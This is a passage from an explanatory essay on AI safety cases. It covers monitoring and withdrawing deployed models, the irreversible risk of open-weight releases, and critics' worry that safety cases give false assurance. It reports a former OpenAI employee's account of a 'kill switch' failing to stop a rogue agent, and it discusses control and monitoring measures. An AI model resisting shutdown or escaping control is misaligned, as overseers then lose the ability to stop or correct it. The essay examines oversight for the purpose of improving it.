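Repository operators can monitor the site and retrieve the waste for a few decades, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it for as long as it is in use and switch it off at any time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring, and restored limited access.

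David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, thinks the company relies on this approach too much. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarizes his argument that fixing problems only as they emerge guarantees failures. He cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Robinson's example shows that a developer's claim that it can withdraw a model also needs testing. Monitoring also does little good if the first failure is catastrophic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license a repository on the promise of later checks alone.

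Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of this ability, because it cannot see how people use their copies, correct faults in them or take them back. Wallace and colleagues note the lack of meaningful interventions after release, so they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much the model added to what people could already do.

A developer can't release an open-weight model for a fixed period and then reassess whether to keep it available, so the case for releasing it has to rest on a prediction about everything people might later do with it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds a way to make a model seriously dangerous. A developer that can withdraw the model has to justify a 2% risk for the coming year. If copies of the weights remain in use for 20 years, the risk over that period is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

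That calculation may overstate the added risk, because after a few years people may be able to get the same help from newer models. Researchers can also study the published copies to help decide on the next release. But the developer cannot undo the first release, and people can keep getting better at retraining and using the old weights. A developer therefore needs a larger safety margin for an open-weight release than for a model it can switch off. OpenAI's researchers expect that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" threshold, and they call for ways to prevent harmful retraining and for investment in society's defenses.

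### False assurance

Some critics think that safety cases could make matters worse. A long document may persuade executives or officials that a system is safe when nobody has good evidence about the most serious risks. It is also expensive to write, and a company in a hurry may write it to justify a decision it has already made. Critics of repository models objected to the word "validated" for a similar reason.

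OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include some protection against this. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors need enough access to check the case, and the company must have a plan for pausing the affected runs at once if new information might invalidate the case.

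These rules would make it harder to ignore an objection, but the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outside challengers, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines also apply only to training by reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. thezvi would welcome all the measures but doubts that together they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He particularly worries about relying on a list of known risks.

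Supporters can reply that developers will make these decisions with or without a safety case, and that a written argument lets other people criticize the reasoning. Outside reviewers could challenge DeepMind's assumption that severe harm requires stealth only because the company had published it. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case, even when the numbers are hard to defend. The reply is weaker when the company keeps the document private or nobody has the power to act on its flaws.

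It would help to know how often a safety case has led a company to change its plans. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether a safety case played any part.
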